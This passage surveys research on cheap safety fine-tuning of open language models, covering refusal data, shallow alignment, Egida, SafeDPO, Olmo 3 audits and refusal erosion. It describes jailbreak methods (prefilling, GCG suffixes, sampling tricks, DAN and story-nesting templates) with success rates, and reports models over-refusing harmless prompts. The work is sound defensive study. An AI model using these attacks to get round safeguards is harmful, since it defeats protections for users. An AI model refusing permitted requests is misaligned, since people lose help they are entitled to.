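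The experiments by Mu and colleagues control the data somewhat better. The model with safety SFT alone and the model with safety SFT and rules learned from the same ideal answers, and adding the rules cut disallowed content from 10.8 to 5.5 per cent. The test prompts were new but covered the same policy as the training prompts, so this result shows an advantage for feedback only on familiar kinds of request. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone also reduced disallowed content, from 28.9 per cent in the corresponding SFT model to 15.1 per cent, possibly because annotators who rate helpfulness also reward politeness. Safety comparisons therefore need care even when nobody has added safety data.

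A team on a small budget can choose between PPO and DPO more easily than between feedback and SFT. DPO is cheaper than PPO, and in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues it had the lower ASR on two of the three test sets. Its main drawback was that the DPO model tended to write long answers, even to harmless questions.

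## Safety-Tuned LLaMAs and Egida: small sets of demonstrations and preference pairs

SFT can be cheaper still. A team that has downloaded a base model has to fine-tune it on ordinary instructions anyway, so the cheapest safety training is to add some refusals to that data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many refusals are needed.

### A few hundred refusals

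Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that red teamers had asked an Anthropic model. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each question as an instruction and to write a safe answer, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of general tasks. Using LoRA, they trained LLaMA 7B on each mixture with just two workstation GPUs.

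Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, or between 2 and 5 per cent of the training data, reduced it substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B behaved similarly. The main measure was the average score from a model trained to rate harmfulness from 0 to 4, so the results don't translate into an ASR.

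Adding the safety examples barely changed the model's capability. With all 2,000 included, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.1 per cent, compared with 77.2 without them, and scores on two other benchmarks changed about as little. But the same model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from the test set XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Ordinary benchmarks contain few such questions, so they did not reveal the problem.

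Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This is plausible, because if nearly every mention of killing or shooting in the data comes with a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing whenever such a word appears, and more examples of the same kind only reinforce that behavior.

The phrasing of the examples mattered too. Models that Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on instructions covering the same topics. Even models trained without safety data tended to disagree when asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, but they would still write an argument for it on request. A small team should therefore vary the form of its examples as well as their subjects. None of these tests used jailbreaks, and Bianchi and colleagues expected expert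 attackers to break the models.

Small sets of demonstrations have remained popular. STAR-1, for example, applies the idea to reasoning models with examples that reason about safety before answering.

### Why a refusal can be shallow

A few hundred examples may be enough because the model has little to learn. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow alignment.

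On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. A base model has already learned from its training text that explanations follow apologies, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the apology likely.

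Released models seem to rely on this shortcut. Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers token by token to a chat model and its base model and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product,

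$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks very safe in testing. But an attacker who supplies the first token faces only the second factor, 0.9.

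Supplying the first tokens of a model's answer is called prefilling. It is trivial with an open-weight model because the user runs the software that generates the answer. When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time. Other attacks exploit the same weakness indirectly. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) searches for a string of odd tokens to add to the prompt, usually to make an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. Changing the sampling settings and trying repeatedly also works, since one of the samples may not start with a refusal.

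Neither SFT nor RLHF does much to prevent this. People who write example answers do not begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the SFT data contain no examples of this switch. RLHF scores the model on answers it wrote itself, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize.

Qi and colleagues' repair is to write the missing examples artificially. Each safety recovery example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text contains the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and then breaks off into the refusal, in the middle of a sentence if necessary. The loss is

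$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. In the second term, $x'$ is a harmless Alpaca instruction and $y'$ is the answer the model gave to it before this training, so this term discourages other changes to the model. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. The procedure required only 256 harmful requests and started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a small team could copy it.

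| Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The largest consistent gains are against prefilling, which the training imitated almost exactly. GCG still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a comparison of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent, but this is weak evidence about over-refusal.

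Qi and colleagues also tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its ASR rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six gradient steps, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. They then changed the fine-tuning loss to keep the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. After full fine-tuning on the same examples, the ASR was 4.6 per cent with this loss and 88.9 per cent with the ordinary one. This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter. The new loss could protect a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it can't stop someone who has the weights, because that person chooses the loss.

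Even when alignment is shallow, a model's internal state can still contain information about harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined that state after inserting, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A linear classifier could use it to separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation became clearer as the answer went on. Ordinary generation makes little use of this information. A classifier attached to the model could use it, but anyone running the weights could remove the classifier.

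*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the problem as a known feature of current models, and tries to address it by having the model write an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision and replies. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, instead of only at the first few tokens. It also made the reply after the decision somewhat more robust. But overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who controls the generated text can interfere there.

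### Egida: pairs made from a model's own failures

The demonstrations described so far contain no attacks. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train finished models against jailbreaks. They built a dataset for this, called Egida, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

To build Egida, researchers took 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. They put each request into 20 jailbreak templates, for instance by phrasing it in the past tense, as a Python exercise or as part of a story within a story. Together with the original requests, this makes 61,830 prompts.

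The pairs are different for each model:

1. The model answers the training prompts, and the researchers keep its unsafe answers. These are the rejected answers.
2. Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small answers the plain version of each request, under an instruction to be as harmless as possible. Llama Guard 3 checks that the answer is safe, and the researchers reviewed the results.
3. The safe answer becomes the preferred answer for every jailbroken version of the same request.

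Mistral was less safe than Phi, but the researchers used its safe answers first because they were fuller. Phi tended to write one-line refusals.

The rejected half of each pair is on-policy data, so training lowers the probability of answers the model actually gives. The method also skips prompts the model already answers safely, so a safer model yields fewer pairs. The four models in the experiment yielded between 2,153 and 6,410 each. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran DPO on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), which their original developers had already trained with DPO.

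Training took at most 1.59 hours on a single H100 GPU for the small models and 10.23 hours for the large ones, or about \$3 and \$20 at cloud prices. The paper gives the 10.23 hours as a single-GPU equivalent. Hugging Face's model card, *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO*, lists 64 GPUs next to that figure, which could be misread as 655 GPU-hours. The actual run would have taken about ten minutes. A team still needs access to enough GPUs to hold the large model, even if it pays for only a few minutes on each.

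The \$20 also excludes the cost of generating the preference pairs and testing whether the training worked. Across the whole project, safety evaluation used 1,524 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while DPO training used 735. A team that copies the final recipe can avoid repeating the 270 training runs behind it, but would still need to test its own model.

The test set shares no topics or attack templates with the training set. Its topics are weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health. Its templates include DAN ("do anything now"), a role-play jailbreak that was among the most effective against the original models. The researchers also combined the same test templates with ALERT, a separate benchmark. The table gives the ASR for each model after training on all its pairs. The Qwen figures come from the 72B model card and HPAI-BSC's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO*.

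| Model | Egida test, before (%) | Egida test, after (%) | ALERT, before (%) | ALERT, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 3.8 | 44.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.4 | 0.9 | 32.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.1 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.5 | 12.5 | 32.9 | 21.0 |

For the Llama models, this is remarkable transfer for \$3 or \$20, but the Qwen models improved much less. Llama 8B became safer than Qwen 72B after 1,000 pairs, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues could not find an explanation in either developer's technical reports. According to their abstract, the most successful attack style works around 5 per cent of the time after training. That can't be true of Qwen 7B, whose average over all styles is 32.2 per cent. A team should try a few hundred pairs on its own model before relying on the headline figures.

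Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 pairs, except for Qwen 7B, which was still improving steadily at the end. The researchers also varied how many topics (1 to 6) and attack styles (1 to 12) the training data covered. More variety helped in some cases, but the number of pairs mattered more. This helps small teams, which can generate more pairs from a few templates. However, the researchers tested with fixed templates, and they did not search for new attacks against the trained models.

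Llama Guard 3 both screened the preferred answers and scored the tests, so some of the gain could come from learning what it classifies as safe. Five of the researchers checked it against their own judgement on 1,000 answers. Excluding answers they marked as uncertain, they agreed with it 77.7 per cent of the time and with one another 75.5 per cent. It is therefore about as reliable as another person, but people evidently disagree a lot about what is unsafe. A fall from 34.7 to 3.8 per cent is much larger than this kind of noise, though I'd be less sure of small differences.

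### What the pairs do to harmless requests

Every preferred answer in Egida is safe and most are refusals, so over-refusal is a risk. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured it with OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On its hard subset, the refusal rate of Qwen 72B rose from 10.2 to 17.0 per cent and that of Qwen 7B from 17.5 to 24.0 per cent. Llama 70B, which had become the safest model, refused over 20 per cent of even the easier full set after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so an answer that opened with an apology and then helped may have counted as a refusal.

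Llama 70B's score also fell sharply on a version of MMLU that compares the wording of free-form answers with the correct ones, while its average on more conventional benchmarks stayed the same, so the training had changed its wording more than its knowledge. With larger datasets of up to 100,000 examples, Llama 8B also began to refuse too much, rejecting about 70 per cent of the hard prompts at 50,000, while Qwen 72B's refusals stayed stable. The Llama models learned safety fastest but also became overcautious, so a single recommended number of pairs can't suit both families.

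One might expect ordinary preference data to counteract this. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tried replacing 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the data with pairs from a general preference dataset, and every mixture was less safe than Egida alone, even when the number of harmful prompts was the same. They recommend against mixing in safe data. (Olmo 3's developers also ran DPO on general preferences, so the question matters beyond this experiment.)

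The recommendation is too broad. The reported results cover the effect of mixing on ASR but not on over-refusal. The general pairs were also a poor test of the remedy, because few are likely to contain harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Mu and colleagues had fixed their human-labelled data by adding examples in which a refusal was the bad answer to a harmless prompt, and such examples are much closer to what Egida lacks.

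### What DPO learns from a pair

Egida is built so that the preferred answer in every pair is safe and the rejected answer is unsafe. In most other preference datasets, annotators may prefer an unsafe answer because it is more useful, and ordinary DPO will then train the model towards that answer.

Constrained RLHF scores helpfulness and safety separately. It maximises the usual helpfulness reward while limiting the average cost $c(x,y)$, which is positive for unsafe answers. The usual implementation trains a reward model and a cost model, then runs PPO with a multiplier that gives the cost more weight whenever the answers are too harmful on average. Because the limit applies to the average, harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

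SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues published in 2025, reduces this to a small change to DPO. It needs a preference for each pair and a label for each answer, $h = 1$ if unsafe and $h = 0$ if safe. If the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair, because neither should win. If both are safe, the helpfulness preference stands. The loss is

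$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta - (h_l - h_w)\,m\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is again the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss and $m$ is a margin that the developer sets. The margin applies only when the rejected answer is unsafe and the preferred one is safe.

In the earlier example of the partner's messages, $\Delta$ had reached 10 with $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss was 0.313. Adding a margin of $m = 2$ raises the loss to $-\log\sigma(1-2) = 1.313$. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(m - \beta\Delta)$, which rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so training keeps widening the gap between the refusal and the instructions long after ordinary DPO's updates would have become small.

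SafeDPO therefore removes the reward model, the cost model, the multiplier and all sampling during training. It also gives safety labels much more weight than Self-MOA does. But because the labels are binary, a slightly careless answer and a recipe for nerve gas count as equally unsafe. Like DPO, SafeDPO also doesn't control which responses gain the lost probability.

The two answers also have to differ enough for DPO to learn from them. The gradient of its loss is

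$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

If both answers begin with the same twenty tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO loss. DPO on two refusals that differ only in their last sentence therefore teaches the model only about that sentence, whereas SFT on either refusal would train every token. In an ablation of Safer-Instruct, a method for generating preference data automatically (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023), DPO added nothing to SFT because the preferred and rejected answers were too alike. It is worth reading a sample of pairs before paying for DPO, because if it's hard to tell which answer is better, SFT on the good answers will probably do as well.

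In Egida's pairs, by contrast, a refusal and a set of instructions differ from the first word, so the model can lower the loss a long way by changing its opening. Qi and colleagues described this shortcut. All of Egida's attacks work through the prompt, so we can't tell from its test results whether the trained models would resist a few prefilled tokens. Recovery examples would be cheap to add. Alignment-Weighted DPO is another method meant to remedy shallow refusals. It trains the model to reason about a request and weights the reasoning and the final answer separately in the preference loss.

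### Choosing prompts by how often the model fails

Egida keeps a prompt if the model fails on it. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, instead measured how often the model failed on each prompt and trained it on the prompts it failed on most often. They used SFT on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which both already had their original safety training.

For each of 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, the model generated 64 answers, and three judge models voted on whether each was harmful. A prompt's hardness is the share of its answers judged harmful. Gupta and colleagues discarded prompts for which none or all of the answers were harmful, leaving 2,388 for the larger model. The remaining prompts are the ones GRPO could learn from. Gupta and colleagues sorted these prompts by hardness, paired each with one of the model's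 own safe answers, and fine-tuned with LoRA on the harder half.

The cut-off for that half was low. The larger model failed on its easiest selected prompts only about 9 per cent of the time, and most of the prompts below the cut-off had succeeded in at most three of 64 attempts.

No teacher model writes the answers, which removes one dependence on other companies' models, but the mining is wasteful, taking 320,000 answers and 960,000 judgements to find about 1,200 training examples. A team could avoid much of this work by sampling fewer answers per prompt, though the ranking would be rougher.

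Training on these examples alone made both models refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. Gupta and colleagues then alternated each hard prompt with a harmless request placed inside the same kind of long role play or hypothetical scenario. The target was again one of the model's own answers, this time a helpful one. In the table, "disguised" prompts are harmless WildJailbreak prompts of this kind, and "plain" prompts are ordinary harmless ones from another dataset.

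| Training | 8B: ASR (%) | 8B: disguised prompts refused (%) | 8B: plain prompts refused (%) | 3B: ASR (%) | 3B: disguised prompts refused (%) | 3B: plain prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half, mixed one to one | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
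| Random half, mixed one to one | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

For the larger model, mixing in harmless prompts cut refusals of plain prompts by more than half but raised the ASR by 3 to 5 points. This is the test that Egida's advice against safe data lacked. Harmless examples do reduce safety somewhat, but the right ones improve usefulness much more. The result also supports the suspicion in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that models over-refuse because their training data lacks harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

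The benefit of choosing the hardest prompts is less clear. In the mixed runs, training on the hardest half gave an ASR about 3 points lower than training on a random half, on both models, but refusals of disguised harmless prompts were 14 to 19 points higher. Hard prompts may just make the model more likely to refuse in general, in which case a team might get the same result by using random prompts and adding fewer harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues kept the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts at one to one, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

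The gains also did not hold on every safety test. On harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, another public dataset, the larger model started with an ASR of 3.2 per cent. Mixed training on the hardest half lowered this to 2.9 per cent, but mixed training on a random half raised it to 4.4. The model trained on the hardest half also refused 14.3 per cent of plain harmless prompts, about three times as many as before. Since the released version was already fairly safe, it might have been the better choice. The 3B model had more to gain. Its ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 20.1 to 3.4 per cent, but its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 5.1 to 19.0 per cent.

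## Olmo 3: how safety changes between training stages

Most of the experiments described so far added one kind of safety training and tested the model before and after. Developers usually train a released model in several stages, most of them for purposes other than safety, and publish only the final weights. Outsiders then can't tell which stage taught the model to refuse, or whether a later stage partly undid that training.

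Olmo 3 is unusual because it is fully open. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared several open model families for their training-data study, *OLMo-Detect*, and found that only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were completely accessible from pretraining to the last stage.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Its training stages follow the order of Tülu 3, a recipe that Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published in 2024. The first stage is SFT on a broad mixture of prompts, including some about safety. The second is DPO on pairs of answers that a judge model has ranked, and the last is RLVR on tasks such as mathematics. OLMo 2 went through the same three stages.

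*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three branches that start from the same base model. Instruct models answer directly, while Think models write out their reasoning first. RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight to RLVR. The institute published the post-training data for all three under the name Dolci. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Stage | Prompts or examples | Of which safety | Outside models involved |
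|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 | 89,642 (4.0%) | DeepSeek R1 wrote the safety answers |
| DPO | 200,000 | 11,881 (5.9%) | Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers, Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones |
| RLVR | 104,869 | No safety category | Qwen3 32B scored the chat answers |

Olmo 3 reuses safety prompts from Tülu 3, which come from WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline or qualify for various reasons. Some may be harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, since WildJailbreak contains both. Safety data makes up 4 per cent of the SFT mix, which is within the range that worked for Bianchi and colleagues, though it has about 45 times as many examples as their largest set. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 have open weights, so a small team could repeat the safety part of the recipe without a proprietary model. Olmo 3 used GPT-4.1 only for other data,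 such as tests for code.

The safety examples seem to have done little harm to capability. In a preliminary experiment, Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 of them to 100,000 reasoning examples and trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on the mixture. The average over nine capability tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of that gain came from a chat benchmark, and ordinary conversation data improved that benchmark's score even more. Both coding scores fell slightly. None of the nine tests measured over-refusal.

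The DPO stage uses delta learning, which only requires that one answer in each pair be clearly better than the other. A strong model writes the preferred answer and a weak one writes the rejected answer, and no judge compares them. On a development version of the 7B Think model, this raised the average capability score from 70.3 to 72.9. Further SFT on the same preferred answers instead lowered it to 64.5, so the gain depended on the contrast with the weak answers.

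For safety prompts, however, this method relies on the stronger model also being the safer one. That is probably true on average, but if Qwen3 32B complies with a harmful request and Qwen3 0.6B refuses, the pair trains Olmo to comply. If both comply, the pair makes a harmful answer more likely relative to a worse-written one. SafeDPO would swap the preferred and rejected answers in the first case and drop the pair in the second. A team would first have to run a judge such as Llama Guard over about 24,000 answers, which takes little compute. Ettinger and colleagues did not report testing this.

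The RLVR stage covers mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and general chat. Some chat prompts come from Tülu 3's SFT data and may touch on safety, but the judge scores those answers for general quality. Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, so little in the prompts or the loss helps preserve refusals.

Training the 32B Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs and cost \$2.75 million at \$2 per GPU-hour. Post-training accounted for about nine of those days. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, costing about \$74,000 in total. A DPO job used 64 GPUs for up to 18 hours and cost up to about \$2,300. Reinforcement learning took five days on what appears to have been 224 GPUs and cost about \$54,000. The team later continued it for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

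The 7B model is closer to what a smaller team might afford. One pass through its reinforcement learning data took seven days on five machines, which would cost about \$13,000 if each machine had eight GPUs. While the team was developing the recipe, testing used another 10 to 20 per cent of the compute budget.

### Twelve checkpoints, one judge

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) audits twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints. It also tests Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, and proposes a repair method called ESPG. The audit uses 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request, and 1,200 from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer was unsafe. The last column gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled,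 as judged by the benchmark's own 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe (%) | AILuminate, unsafe (%) | SORRY-Bench, own judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Instruct-SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct-DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct-RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Think-SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think-DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think-RL | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
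| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero, precise instructions | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

SFT produced nearly all of the safety gains. In the Instruct branch, it cut unsafe answers by 92 per cent on SORRY-Bench and 86 per cent on AILuminate. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both benchmarks and according to both judges. RLVR lowered the Think model's unsafe rate again on both benchmarks but made no clear difference to the Instruct model's. The final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as its SFT checkpoint.

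The increase in unsafe answers under DPO is well supported on AILuminate, where the Instruct model's count rose from about 58 to 107. If prompts are treated as independent, the increase is about four standard errors for Instruct and about three for Think. The increase is less well supported on SORRY-Bench, where the Instruct model's count rose from 13 to 23 and neither branch's increase reaches two standard errors. Latif and colleagues reported paired tests only between the final Think and Instruct models. Think was less safe than Instruct by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

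The RL-Zero models had no safety training, yet their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3 to 55.7 per cent. The general model was much less safe than the base model, perhaps because it was rewarded for full and cooperative answers to any request. The low rate for the precise-instructions model is harder to interpret, because its reward came from a program that checks constraints such as length or wording, and an answer can meet these with little substance. A judge that looks for harmful assistance would rate such an answer safe even though the model had not learned to refuse.

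The institute's safety scores agree only in part with the audit. For the 32B Instruct model, the score (higher is safer) fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO. For the 7B Think model, it rose from 65.8 to 67.7 after DPO and to 70.7 after reinforcement learning, but in the audit, the same model became less safe after DPO. The two evaluations used different prompts and scoring, and a combined score can rise because a model stops refusing harmless requests. The longer reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 Think raised the 32B model's score from 68.8 to 83.6, so training without a safety category can evidently improve safety a great deal, at least on that suite.

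### What the stages have in common, and what they don't

Olmo's training stages differ in their data as well as their objectives, so the audit isn't enough to conclude that DPO is bad for safety. The same DPO loss made Llama 8B much safer when the pairs came from Egida. Olmo's pairs were mainly about other things, and the responses to safety prompts were ranked by the strength of the model that wrote them. The Think and Instruct branches also used different data, so the gap between them can't show that reasoning itself makes a model less safe.

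Each checkpoint gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. Latif and colleagues tested how much this choice affects the results for Instruct-SFT by also sampling at higher temperatures. Up to a temperature of 1.0, the unsafe rate stayed between 3.0 and 4.1 per cent on SORRY-Bench and between 5.2 and 6.4 per cent on AILuminate. The AILuminate range includes a rerun of the original setting, which first gave 4.8 per cent, so differences of half a point mean little. At a temperature of 1.3, the rates rose to 8.3 per cent on SORRY-Bench and 14.1 per cent on AILuminate.

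The choice of judge has a larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 3.0 per cent of Instruct-SFT's SORRY-Bench answers as unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge counted 14.2 per cent as fulfilling the request. Latif and colleagues say their labels are model judgements that no human has validated. Comparisons between checkpoints are more trustworthy than the absolute rates because the same judge scored all the answers, though changes in style between checkpoints may still affect its scores.

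The main omission is that Latif and colleagues did not measure over-refusal for these checkpoints. Instruct-SFT may have had the lowest unsafe rate partly because it refused too many harmless requests. If so, DPO could have made the model more useful while making it less safe.

### How general preference training could erode refusal

A general preference dataset consists mostly of harmless requests, for which the better answer is nearly always the one that helps. The rejected answer may be evasive or apologetic, and DPO lowers its probability. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, this can also change how it responds to requests it should refuse. The reference model in the DPO loss does little to prevent this, since the loss compares it with the trained model only on the answers in the training pairs.

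Shallow refusals are particularly vulnerable to general training because they depend on a few opening tokens. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 90 per cent of the time on a borderline request and 99.9 per cent of the time on a blatant one. The natural log-odds of refusal are 2.2 and 6.9. If general training lowers both by 3, the refusal rate falls to 31 per cent on the borderline request but only to 98 per cent on the blatant one. A test that always takes the most likely token would show a complete reversal on the borderline request and no change on the blatant one. It would also miss the early decline on the borderline request, when refusal was still the more likely opening.

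If this simplified account is right, refusal should decline even when the training data contain nothing harmful, and it should decline more on requests that are less obviously harmful.

### One pipeline, different pretraining

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran an experiment in July 2026 that is relevant to both predictions. They mainly tested whether the last text used in pretraining affects how much refusal a model later loses. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single type of source. The two most important sources were ordinary web text and safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers.

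All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with AI feedback. For each set of harmful requests, Lu and colleagues measured erosion,

$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{after}},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of requests that the model refuses. This separates how much refusal a model loses from how much it had to begin with. After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests on average and the safety copy 88.2 per cent, and they were also closely matched on capability and instruction following.

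DPO lowered the refusal rate of the web copy by 32.2 points and that of the safety copy by 24.0. The drops were smallest on AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful requests, at 11.7 and 8.4 points. On the unsafe half of XSTest, whose prompts closely resemble harmless ones, they were 51.9 and 35.7 points. The account of borderline requests predicts this pattern, but other explanations would also fit it.

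Lu and colleagues then varied the later training and the model. The table shows the average loss of refusal across the three test sets, with three training seeds in each case. With GRPO, they trained the models on one of two arithmetic tasks, either finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers or combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Later training | Web copy: refusal lost (points) | Safety copy: refusal lost (points) |
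|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| GRPO, greatest common divisor | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO, reaching a target number | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, Pythia 1B instead of OLMo 2 | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The loss was smaller with Chatbot Arena votes partly because that run had about 160 steps, compared with 469 for the UltraFeedback run. A lower learning rate also reduced the losses, but the gap between the copies remained.

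The most surprising result is that the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal after training on arithmetic, even though finding a greatest common divisor has nothing to do with helpfulness and Lu and colleagues kept the KL penalty in place. This means a preference for helpful answers can't be the whole explanation. It seems refusal can weaken simply because the new objective doesn't reward it. The safety copy learned the arithmetic equally well, so learning less doesn't explain its smaller drop in refusal.

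The order of the pretraining text also mattered. Lu and colleagues gave two further copies the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. DPO lowered scores by 2.6 points on AdvBench and 34.8 on XSTest when the safety text came last, and by 12.7 and 50.7 points when it came first. The type of text had a less consistent effect. Mathematical text and a second kind of web text gave no protection, and neither did text about norms for AI behaviour, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Synthetic educational text helped on some tests, and after DPO the copy trained on it had an average refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the safety copy.

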